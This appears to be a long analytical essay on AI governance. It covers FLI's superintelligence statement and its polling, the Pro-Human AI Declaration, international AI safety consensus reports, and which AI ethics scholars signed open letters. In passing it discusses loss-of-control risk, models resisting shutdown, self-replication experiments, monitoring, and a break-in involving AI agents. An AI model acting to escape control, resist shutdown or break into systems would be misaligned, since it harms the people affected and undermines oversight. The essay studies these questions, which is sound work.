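Bryson Gillette grouped the answers on how each technology should be developed. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the split of the "not bought in" group for expert-level AI.

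| View | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not bought in: never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Not bought in: develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in: develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% is the sum of the first two rows for superhuman AI, and almost half of those respondents wanted the technology never to exist. The 5% includes only those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". FLI called this the status quo, but "normal business processes" describes how companies were developing AI in 2025 at least as well, so it is fairer to compare 64% with 16%. Tegmark's 95% also includes people who were undecided or happy with normal business processes.

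The low figure for fast development also depends on how the question was worded. Bryson Gillette separately asked people whether they supported various approaches to AI. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported "unrestricted development", as did 39% of those who knew least about what AI could do. The second group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone make up nearly 6% of all respondents.

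Still, the general finding looks sound. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64%, coincidentally the same share as on the earlier question, supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. Opposition also rose with knowledge of AI's abilities. Among those who knew most, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who knew least.

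The poll also gives a rough idea of whether the second condition could ever be met. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone waiting for that agreement then supported it, about half of Americans would be in favour. Adding the whole ambiguous group would bring this to about two thirds. It is unclear whether either figure would count as "strong" buy-in.

### Who signed and who stayed away

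The signatories were more politically diverse than those of any earlier statement. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. So did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under presidents of both parties. Religious signatories included Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Prince Harry, Kate Bush and Richard Branson also signed, and Harrison Dupré, in *Steves Unite*, called the list "staggeringly idiosyncratic". The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

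This breadth helps FLI politically, since neither American party can easily dismiss the statement as the other's cause. The expertise on whether superintelligence is possible or near comes only from the scientists who signed, such as Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had both signed the extinction statement, didn't sign this one. Gizmodo pointed out that FLI quoted them on the campaign's website, along with three other non-signatories, Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. A hurried reader could easily have assumed that all five had signed.

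Some less senior people in the industry did sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also names Emad Mostaque, who had qualified his support for the pause letter within days of signing it.

### 71,390 or 134,015?

The statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, "including 5,000 from the same petition by Ekō", a campaign group that runs large online petitions. The Future of Life Institute lists the statement among its open letters with 134,015 signatures.

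The two counts most likely come from different dates. FLI had more than 15,000 names on launch day, Mowshowitz saw 32,214 soon afterwards, and FLI reported almost 65,000 in its newsletter around the end of October. A count of 71,390 would fit a date a few days or weeks later. The card with the higher figure appears beside another FLI text dated 24 March 2026, so it must date from at least five months after the statement.

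Partner petitions may account for some of the increase. On launch day, a forum user called plex guessed that Ekō checked names less strictly and that FLI added them to its total. FLI's reference to Ekō confirms the second part but not the first. FLI doesn't say on either page how many of the later names came from partners. The higher figure is best read as the number of people who had signed somewhere by spring 2026 or later, not the number whose identity FLI had checked. Even so, it is about four times the 31,810 that *FLI Open Letters* gives for the pause letter.

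### "Not a ban"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said in FLI's press release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, had a significant chance of causing human extinction.

Russell has a point about the burden of proof. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But the sentence he signed uses the word "prohibition", and the Center for AI Safety called it a "moratorium" in its newsletter. His description also leaves out the second condition, under which a company could take every safety measure he would ask for and still have to stop because the public said no.

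One reader objected under Mowshowitz's post that no technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. This is roughly right historically, since regulators usually approve products without requiring scientific consensus or evidence of public support. FLI's conditions are therefore stricter than those for drugs. Whether that seems reasonable depends on whether one thinks superintelligence could kill everybody or expects it to be a better computer program.

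### The enforcer's power

The most developed criticism came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI at the White House earlier that year. Ball considered the statement counterproductive and thought that any concrete version of it "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so an effective ban would need worldwide enforcement, which in Mowshowitz's summary means a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". Ball thought the statement let people support the goal without facing what a ban would require.

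Ball also objected to the conditions. He claimed he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He was concerned about a ban that lasts until someone proves safety, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Kokotajlo, who assumed FLI had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. But Ball's worry makes sense, because scientists can't reach a consensus on how to control very capable systems without studying fairly capable ones, and a nervous regulator might forbid that research as well. If the regulator allowed only its own laboratory to do the work, that laboratory would be in a position to build the first superintelligence.

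Several supporters of the statement answered Ball. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, defended vague statements of values, arguing that people need to know how many others share a concern before they can work out a plan. He also asked why Ball's imagined world body would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Another participant, Simeon, pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without giving one body unchecked power.

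Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out. He is right, and the difference matters more than Mowshowitz allowed. An inspector in a factory can see a nine-year-old at a loom, but nobody can tell from a training run whether it will produce superintelligence. This is a reason to doubt that a simple inspection system would work, but it doesn't refute Tegmark's point that people can reasonably ask for a ban before designing one.

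The fear of concentrated power also applies to having no ban. In FLI's poll, 65% of respondents thought the power that superhuman AI would give its creator was a good reason not to develop it. Governments would at least have to set up an enforcement agency and could write limits into its mandate, whereas a company that won the race would face only existing laws. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, added that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. This is encouraging evidence that the United States and China can agree on something, but weak evidence that they could enforce a ban on superintelligence, because each government controls its own nuclear weapons and doesn't need to inspect the other's companies to keep the promise.

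Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz noted that Krishnan doesn't expect even human-level AI soon. If Krishnan is right, a sensible version of the ban would stop very little for years, though it could stop a lot if regulators were more worried than he is.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 FLI brought a coalition together in New Orleans to approve a much longer text. Hardin (2026) announced it on 4 March in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, "the human experience", liberty, and corporate accountability. One of the principles is the superintelligence clause.

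| | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| What signers accept | One sentence | The "spirit" of 33 principles |
| When a ban may end | Scientists agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, and the public strongly supports it | Scientists agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely, and the public strongly supports it |
| Work | Only in the context paragraph | Shared prosperity; democratic support for changes to work |
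| Children | Not mentioned | No exploiting their emotional attachment; safety tests for chatbots |
| Corporate power | Not mentioned | No monopolies or bailouts; liability; criminal penalties for some executives |

The change from "will" to "can" makes the first condition easier to meet. If one laboratory showed that a safe method exists but its competitors ignored it, scientists might agree that superintelligence *can* be built safely without believing that it *will* be.

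The Declaration offers much more to people concerned about harms that AI already causes. It would require companies to test chatbots, as if they were drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Companies would also have to label realistic AI-generated content, give people control of their personal data, and accept legal liability for defects. But the 33 principles never name discrimination, bias or surveillance, which the pause letter also left out.

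The Declaration's principles also cover labour only briefly. They call for AI's benefits to be shared broadly and for decisions about how AI transforms work to have democratic support, but they don't cover pay, monitoring at work or the right to organise. Three labour bodies still backed the Declaration: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the main American union federation. The AFL-CIO institute published its own supplement on the same day, which appears beneath the text on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website. In it, the institute supported the "spirit" of the principles, refused to "concede" that AI adoption was inevitable, and added eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. None of the eight concerns superintelligence, so the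 institute's support is poor evidence that American unions want to ban it.

The extinction statement deliberately avoided a long list of proposals. FLI offered 33 principles but asked signers to agree only with their spirit. That allowed more people to sign but made each signature less informative. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Meredith Whittaker of Signal, who in 2023 had dismissed talk of existential risk as a "ghost story", also signed. She may have done so because she supports the superintelligence clause, or for the sake of privacy and corporate accountability.

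Suleyman's signature is harder to interpret. He was among the company leaders who hadn't signed in October, and he heads a Microsoft division that is trying to build what he calls superintelligence "aligned with human interests". In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us". His name is now among the first on the Declaration's website. Taken literally, the superintelligence clause would stop his project until scientists and the public had agreed to it. If he agrees only with the clause's spirit, he can still decide for himself what counts as a runaway system.

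The website gives totals of 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The list of organisations includes Public Citizen and Common Cause, as well as a river club and a maker of guitar pickups. At least a dozen names on that list appear twice.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) tested the principles on 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that 69% agreed with the superintelligence clause and 9% disagreed, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. That was the lowest agreement for any individual principle in FLI's summary, compared with 83% who wanted powerful systems to have an off switch. Poll respondents tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the gap between the principles is more informative than the 69% itself.

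Ekō is also collecting public signatures for the Declaration. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) presents it as a fight against "billionaires like Musk and Altman". A second sign-up page, Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), has a goal of a million signatures but shows only the Declaration's five headings. Anyone who signs there without following a link to the full text will not learn that they are supporting a ban on superintelligence.

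Some of the same people later formed the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its founders include more than 50 organisations and FLI's director, Anthony Aguirre. The coalition plans to coordinate policy, build "safe, open, and fair" AI systems, and work with countries other than the United States and China. Its five areas of work don't include a ban on superintelligence.

### FLI's demands in autumn 2026

FLI also planned to spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which elected senators in November 2026. Two days after the vote, Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy and hardly a neutral judge, gave FLI's verdict on the Senate results in *The pro-human movement is winning*. The campaign was for AI safety rules in general, so the results can't show how many voters wanted superintelligence banned.

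By then FLI was also asking for something more immediate than a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't yet exist. In September heads of state published a joint call for control of the most advanced models. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. That is a better target for a regulator than superintelligence, because companies are already doing it and an inspector could ask how much of their research AI carries out. A few days earlier, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, had welcomed leaders' calls for coordination but added that the urgency required "practical solutions". Ball had made much the same complaint about FLI's own sentence a year before.

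## Scientific consensus: papers that cover social harms and loss of control

A consensus paper sets out what many researchers jointly accept about AI risks. Unlike most signers of an open letter, its writers can argue over the drafts. They also cite evidence that readers can check, and they can write down where they disagree.

A report that records disagreement can include people who wouldn't sign the same letter. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of losing control of AI this century at 20%, and a colleague thinks the idea is absurd. Probably only the first would sign a letter about the danger. But both could help write a report which states that experts disagree widely and cites the best arguments on each side. They would agree on the state of the debate without agreeing on the danger. So a report with a hundred contributors doesn't show that all hundred accept any particular claim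 in it, and it couldn't by itself meet the condition of "broad scientific consensus" that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) attached to building superintelligence.

The Beijing scientists called their list of red lines a consensus statement, although it was a set of demands from one meeting. Four other documents come closer to a scientific consensus, but they differ greatly in how much space they give to social harms and to loss of control.

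### Twenty-five authors in Science

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) described *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* as a "short consensus paper". The 25 authors include Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They posted a first version in October 2023, and *Science* published the revised article in May 2024. The consensus was among the 25 authors, who concede in the same abstract that researchers do not agree on how extreme risks from AI arise or how to manage them.

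As with any scientific article, each author shares responsibility for the whole text. Any of them could have objected to a draft, but readers cannot tell whether anyone did.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" has eight paragraphs on risks. The first, on social harms, warns that AI could amplify injustice, worsen global inequality and make surveillance pervasive. The next six cover how autonomous systems might acquire bad goals and escape human control. The last describes misinformation and discrimination as "already evident today" and argues that addressing present or future harms is "not a question of either/or" because the two often have similar mechanisms and solutions.

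The proposals in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" only partly support this. Legal liability and whistleblower protection would help both groups of researchers, and the paper called for whistleblower protection two weeks before AI company staff published their letter on the right to warn. But only one of its nine research challenges concerns bias. The paper also called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on "AI safety and ethical use". A company with a $3 billion AI research budget could comply by spending the required $1 billion entirely on preventing loss of control.

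The 2023 preprint was titled "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", without the word "extreme" that appears in the later title. Both abstracts list social harms, malicious uses and loss of control, in that order, so the range of dangers stayed the same. Still, the later title would give a scholar of hiring discrimination more reason to skip the article.

No one who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" took part, and neither did Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson or Deborah Raji. David Krueger took part, and he had also signed the FAccT statement.

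### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed in November 2023 to commission a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) require an open process and comprehensive coverage of the systems in scope. In a press release, the government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one of the models for the report. The report makes no policy recommendations, which removes one of the main reasons people had for refusing to sign letters.

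*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the second edition, describes how it was written and reviewed. A team of more than 30 people wrote drafts and sent them to specialists. A combined draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility.

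Present-harm researchers and critics of the 2023 letters helped produce the report. Raji helped write the interim edition. Nelson and Narayanan were senior advisers to the interim and 2026 editions. Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the pause letter, also advised on both. Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan had called the pause letter misleading, joined the writing group for 2026, as did the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the 2026 draft.

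Contributing to the report commits a person to less than signing an open letter or appeal does. According to its disclaimer, the 2026 edition does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any individual writer or adviser, so quoting it as Narayanan's opinion on loss of control would be unfair.

### Three categories

The writers sort risks by how the harm comes about:

- *Malicious use*: somebody uses AI to do harm, for example to make a fake nude image or plan an attack with a virus.
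- *Malfunctions*: the system does something that its developer or user did not want.
- *Systemic risks*: so many people and companies adopt AI that it harms society, even if each system works as its owner intended. Job losses are an example.

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report does not sort risks by when they might occur, which is usually where disagreement between the ethics and safety groups begins. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists the report's malfunction risks as unreliable systems, bias and loss of control. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to Black patients therefore falls in the same category as a model that resists being shut down. The report's systemic risks include privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration in a few companies.

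The paper assessed the evidence for each risk separately and did not rank the risks. This made its classification acceptable to people with opposite priorities, but a minister who could fund only one research programme would find no advice on which to choose.

Page counts are a rough guide to emphasis. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024) has about two pages on bias as a risk, three on ways to make models fairer, and three on loss of control. In the 2026 edition, loss of control has eight pages, one more than any other risk, and bias no longer has a section.

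Bengio explained that the team had narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, because uncertainty is greatest there. According to a footnote, this excluded bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. The team wanted to complement other work, including that of the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations created in August 2025. Avoiding duplication is sensible, but it means that bias and loss of control are no longer covered in the same chapter. Bias still appears in a table of examples, which lists "inaccurate and biased medical information" under hallucination.

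The 2026 edition still covers many present harms, including scams, sexual deepfakes, falling demand for some young workers, and loneliness among some users of companion apps.

### How the wording on loss of control changed

All three editions briefly describe what experts think about the likelihood of losing control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) quotes the January 2025 passage.

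| Edition | Opinions described | Period |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Researchers debate how likely it is | Not specified |
| January 2025 | Some think it implausible; some think it likely; some think it modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention | "The next several years" |
| February 2026 | Some think it implausible; others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it would be so severe | Not specified |

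The January 2025 version is the most informative. The February 2026 version groups people who expect loss of control with those who only think it worth preparing for, so someone who puts the chance at 2% is counted with someone who puts it at 60%, although they would probably want very different policies. It also drops the time limit, so it no longer distinguishes sceptics about the next five years from sceptics about the next century.

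No edition's summary of these opinions says how many experts hold each one. "Some" could mean three people or half the field.

The 2026 edition better explains why experts disagree. The interim edition attributed the disagreement partly to different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks. The 2026 edition attributes it to different views on what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Researchers can investigate each of these questions separately.

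Considering deployment also partly answers the complaint that talk of runaway AI excuses companies from responsibility. In the 2026 account, a system can cause loss of control only if people give it, or let it gain, the opportunity. Somebody decides to let an agent rent computers and move money, which gives it opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Bengio and colleagues also define deception and similar abilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, so a reader can accept the analysis without believing that any AI system has a mind.

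This part of the report was soon out of date because careful review takes time. The report, published in February, used evidence from before December 2025. It judged that AI agents could reliably finish some half-hour programming tasks but could not yet operate on their own for long periods. The Hugging Face break-in came within a few months. It was not loss of control in the report's sense, because people could still stop OpenAI's agents, but a minister who relied on the report would have been badly prepared for it.

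### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on which AI safety research the world most needed. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and FLI's Max Tegmark, had prepared a draft from the International Report and other lists of priorities. The committee revised it several times after participants commented in writing and in person. The final text is supposed to contain only "points of broad consensus".

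Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, along with American and Chinese academics. Competitors could agree because the organisers emphasised research that gives nobody much of a commercial advantage. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. They also limited the scope to technical research on general-purpose AI, excluding policy, but acknowledged that technical solutions would not be sufficient.

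Social harms get much less space than control. Song and colleagues recommend field tests of AI's effects on inequality, labour, privacy, misinformation and mental health, mostly in a single paragraph. Loss of control has its own section, and much of the monitoring and oversight research described elsewhere in the document would also help to prevent it. The best-known participant who studies AI's present harms was Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems for bias and other flaws.

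The 2025 document quotes the International Report and then cites the extinction statement to show how far experts differed on loss of control. The Center for AI Safety had collected the statement's signatures to create common knowledge, but the document uses them as evidence for one side of an unresolved question, which is probably a fairer use of them.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) gives more space to harms that people are already suffering. Its seven policy areas now include child safety and mental health, but none is devoted to discrimination or surveillance. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in a year.

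On child safety, the writers call the science "comparatively mature" and blame slow progress on a lack of common standards and adoption. In 2023, FAccT's leaders had made a similar point about AI harms.

The section on loss of control no longer contains the passage about experts disagreeing, so someone who read only this section would not learn that some experts consider the scenario implausible. It now describes new experiments on abilities such as self-replication and reports "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems could become like invasive species in cyberspace. It still concludes that current systems are incapable of causing a full loss of control, and it acknowledges that assessing the risk is more a matter of prediction than of empirical science.

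### Agreement about evidence

"Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (*Science*, 2025) looked for common ground elsewhere. Its 20 authors, as listed in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), include Nelson, Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, all prominent in the debate over AI's present harms. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford is the first author, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang are also authors. The paper developed from a 2024 online proposal by 17 of the same people.

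The paper argues that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before release and protecting outsiders who study AI systems in good faith. Social harms and loss of control are not its main subject, and it takes no position on which deserves more attention. As with the safe-harbour letter of 2024, researchers can support these proposals whichever kind of harm they study.

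It is hard to decide what to do before the evidence arrives. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. A city can count the families who wrongly lost their benefits, but there are no past cases of AI permanently escaping human control. Requiring equally solid evidence for both dangers will therefore tend to favour action on lost benefits.

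The International Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose useless rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Bommasani's group offered a partial answer, which is that a government can require a company to disclose its test results without first proving that its model is dangerous, though disclosure does not help the government decide whether to stop a training run.

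### Hidden dissent

Panel members who still disagreed with the near-final text of the interim International Report could have an objection printed at the back. This addressed a common criticism of consensus documents, that they make experts look more united than they are.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, was the only one of the 32 members to dissent formally from the report. He found its tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also criticized it for a significant omission, the lack of material on human-rights assessments, which present-harm researchers care about.

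The procedure offered this option only to government nominees, not to senior advisers such as Nelson or to the writers. The 2026 edition has no section of differing views, and its writers described their disagreements more mildly. The interim contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and Knott's university slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*, quote the same words from the January 2025 edition. In 2026 the writers said only that contributors "differ on some points".

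The United States had a representative on the interim panel but is not among the countries listed in 2026. According to Bengio, it commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is not publicly known whether the government objected to the contents or was simply withdrawing from international agreements.

The 2026 report puts disagreement in the body of the text, where more people will read it than at the back. Its section on loss of control cites researchers who think extinction is plausible and others who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. This protects minority opinions better than a letter does, but it doesn't show which contributors hold them or who lost an argument over the wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes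 to the UN panel's annual report, and approving the text by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Publishing the vote counts would be even more useful, because readers could see whether one member or a third of the council disagreed.

### Who chooses the experts

Critics can also object that the same people keep writing these documents. The table shows some of the overlap, counting all editions.

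| Person | Science, 2024 | International Report | Singapore Consensus | Science, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Author | Chair | Committee | No |
| Stuart Russell | Author | Senior adviser | Committee | No |
| Sören Mindermann | Author | Scientific lead, then adviser | Writing coordinator | No |
| Dawn Song | Author | Senior adviser | Committee | Author |
| Arvind Narayanan | No | Senior adviser | No | Author |
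| Alondra Nelson | No | Senior adviser | No | Author |

Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the only person who worked on all four documents. Three of them share much of their leadership, and Bengio and Russell had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The agreement among these three documents that loss of control deserves serious research should not count as three independent findings.

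This does not mean that Bengio used the International Report to promote his own view. The report gives the sceptics' position and states that current systems could not cause loss of control. The choice of subject is a stronger reason to suspect bias. Both the International Report and the Singapore Consensus cover only general-purpose AI. Even if Narayanan won every argument about the wording, they would still exclude simple programs that wrongly stop families' benefits, however many families those programs hurt.

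*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, by the system-safety researcher Roel Dobbe, criticised the 2025 edition for treating safety as mainly a technical matter. Bengio's team later included Dobbe among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, but that edition covers fewer social harms than the 2025 one.

Companies are another possible source of bias. Bengio kept them out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next one. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that industry had no influence over the content, but also that the writers included feedback from industry leaders "where needed". Both statements can be true only if "influence" means control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the 2026 draft. Consulting them makes sense because they know things about their models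 that outsiders don't. The writers could remove most of the suspicion of bias by publishing the companies' comments alongside their own replies.

Giving the job to an academic body would change the imbalance but not remove it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes one of the largest AI research conferences for the role. Its members would not need a government's nomination, but most of them build or study models. Many of the people who study the effects on the families publish at another conference, FAccT.

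## Which AI ethics scholars signed

Several AI ethics scholars signed the pause letter, the extinction statement or the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The best-known critics of the 2023 statements signed none of the three, as far as the public lists show. The number of scholars who signed varies widely across reasonable definitions of "AI ethics scholar".

### Three definitions

The simplest rule is to count as an AI ethics scholar everyone who has published at FAccT or AIES, the field's two main conferences. Anyone can check this, and it doesn't depend on what people call themselves. But it ignores what the papers are about. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, for example, qualifies through a paper on how present-day AI could add to existential risk. The paper appeared at AIES in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's footnote in the pause letter.

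She also signed the extinction statement, although she had objected to the pause letter that cited her. Her name is on a copy of the Center for AI Safety's list from 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's launch.

Another rule is to count people who hold a public role in the field, such as running an institute or advising a government. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, qualifies because she chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. So does Danielle Allen, a political theorist who directed Harvard's ethics centre. Both appear in *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog's early copy of the pause letter's signatories. Marian Croak, who signed the extinction statement, qualifies through her job running Google's centre for responsible AI. The drawback is that employers assign these roles, and a company can give an engineer a "responsible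 AI" title without requiring any publications on the subject.

The last option is to rely on how signers described themselves. About two dozen of the roughly 1,340 entries in the blog's copy mention ethics, and about 15 of those connect it with AI, robots or technology. The 15 include Alan Winfield, the professor of robot ethics, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft, but also an executive coach whose clients work in AI ethics. This method also misses Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies how developers deal with unfairness in their systems but signed only as an assistant professor.

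Seth Lazar is hard to classify under any rule. The blog's copy lists him among the early signers of the pause letter, as a professor of philosophy. His service on FAccT's executive committee gives him a public role, but his entry doesn't contain the word "ethics". If the entry is genuine, he supported a pause in March, co-wrote a rebuttal of the extinction statement in May, and was one of the first signatories of the FAccT statement in June, so he belongs with both the scholars who sign and those who refuse.

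The definition of an AI ethics scholar used so far is a researcher whose main published work concerns the social and moral effects of deployed AI. This is closer to what most people mean by the term, but applying it takes judgement about each person, and someone who has already seen the list of signers can easily judge in whatever way suits their argument.

### A panel chosen in advance

Choosing the people before checking whether they signed is a fairer method. The panel here has eight members. Four co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" and responded to the pause letter in March 2023. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens to Shape the Future* (2025) names the other four, who were the keynote speakers at FAccT's 2025 conference in Athens: Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven, Kristian Lum of Google DeepMind and Molly Crockett of Princeton.

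| Panel member | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Global Call | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | Publicly rejected it | Publicly criticised it | Not on the list | No documented signature |
| Timnit Gebru | Publicly rejected it | No documented signature | Not on the list | No documented signature |
| Angelina McMillan-Major | Publicly rejected it | No documented signature | Not on the list | No documented signature |
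| Margaret Mitchell | Publicly rejected it | No documented signature | Not on the list | No documented signature |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | No documented signature | No documented signature | Not on the list | No documented signature |
| Nathalie Smuha | No documented signature | No documented signature | Not on the list | No documented signature |
| Kristian Lum | No documented signature | No documented signature | Not on the list | No documented signature |
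| Molly Crockett | No documented signature | No documented signature | Not on the list | No documented signature |
| Share who signed | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | 0 of 8 | No reliable figure |

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the only appeal for which a signing rate can be calculated. Its *Individual Signatories* lists the signers beyond the headline names, and none of the eight scholars was on either list in May 2026.

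The evidence for the other three statements is much weaker. The blog's copy of the pause letter's list covers about 4% of the 31,810 signatures that the Future of Life Institute eventually counted. It is also unreliable, because it repeats some people and gives two different men the same description, as a retired senator with a Stanford doctorate. The copy of the extinction list has about 375 names and ends with a button for showing more, and the Center for AI Safety later added more signatories. For the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement names a few dozen prominent supporters. None of the eight is among them, but this is very weak evidence that they didn't sign, because the statement has tens of thousands of other signatories.

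The panel is biased towards non-signers. Half its members had published a rebuttal of the pause letter, so they predictably hadn't signed it. They had also criticised the beliefs of the people behind it, which made them unlikely to sign anything similar later. The four keynote speakers, who make up the other half, are more informative but a very small sample.

If one in five AI ethics scholars had signed the Global Call, a random group of eight would still contain no signers about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and a random group of four about 41% of the time. If half had signed, a group of eight would contain no signers only 0.4% of the time. So the panel is good evidence against the idea that most leading ethics scholars backed the call, but it is consistent with either nobody or a sizeable minority having signed.

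Some of the eight do sign group statements. Venkatasubramanian and Gebru, for example, both signed the FAccT statement, so a general dislike of signing shared texts doesn't explain their absence from the Global Call's list.

### Signers outside the panel

Many other people who work on AI's social effects signed at least one of these letters or appeals. They can't go into the count, because searching lists of signatories finds only the ethics scholars who signed. But their signatures disprove the claim that the whole field stayed away.

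The most prominent AI ethics scholar to sign is Kate Crawford, whose book *Atlas of AI* describes the labour and natural resources that AI consumes. She and Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, are among the headline signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The longer list includes Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy; Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of the Danish group DataEthics; Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Digital Futures Lab in India; and Wendell Wallach, who used to chair technology and ethics studies at a Yale bioethics centre. Fabian Lütz of the University of Lausanne, who lists himself as a researcher in algorithmic discrimination, also signed, although the call doesn't mention discrimination.

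| Statement | Examples of signers who work on AI ethics or its social effects |
|---|---|
| Pause letter | Danielle Allen, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, Alan Winfield, Jeroen van den Hoven, Kenneth Holstein |
| Extinction statement | Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Marian Croak |
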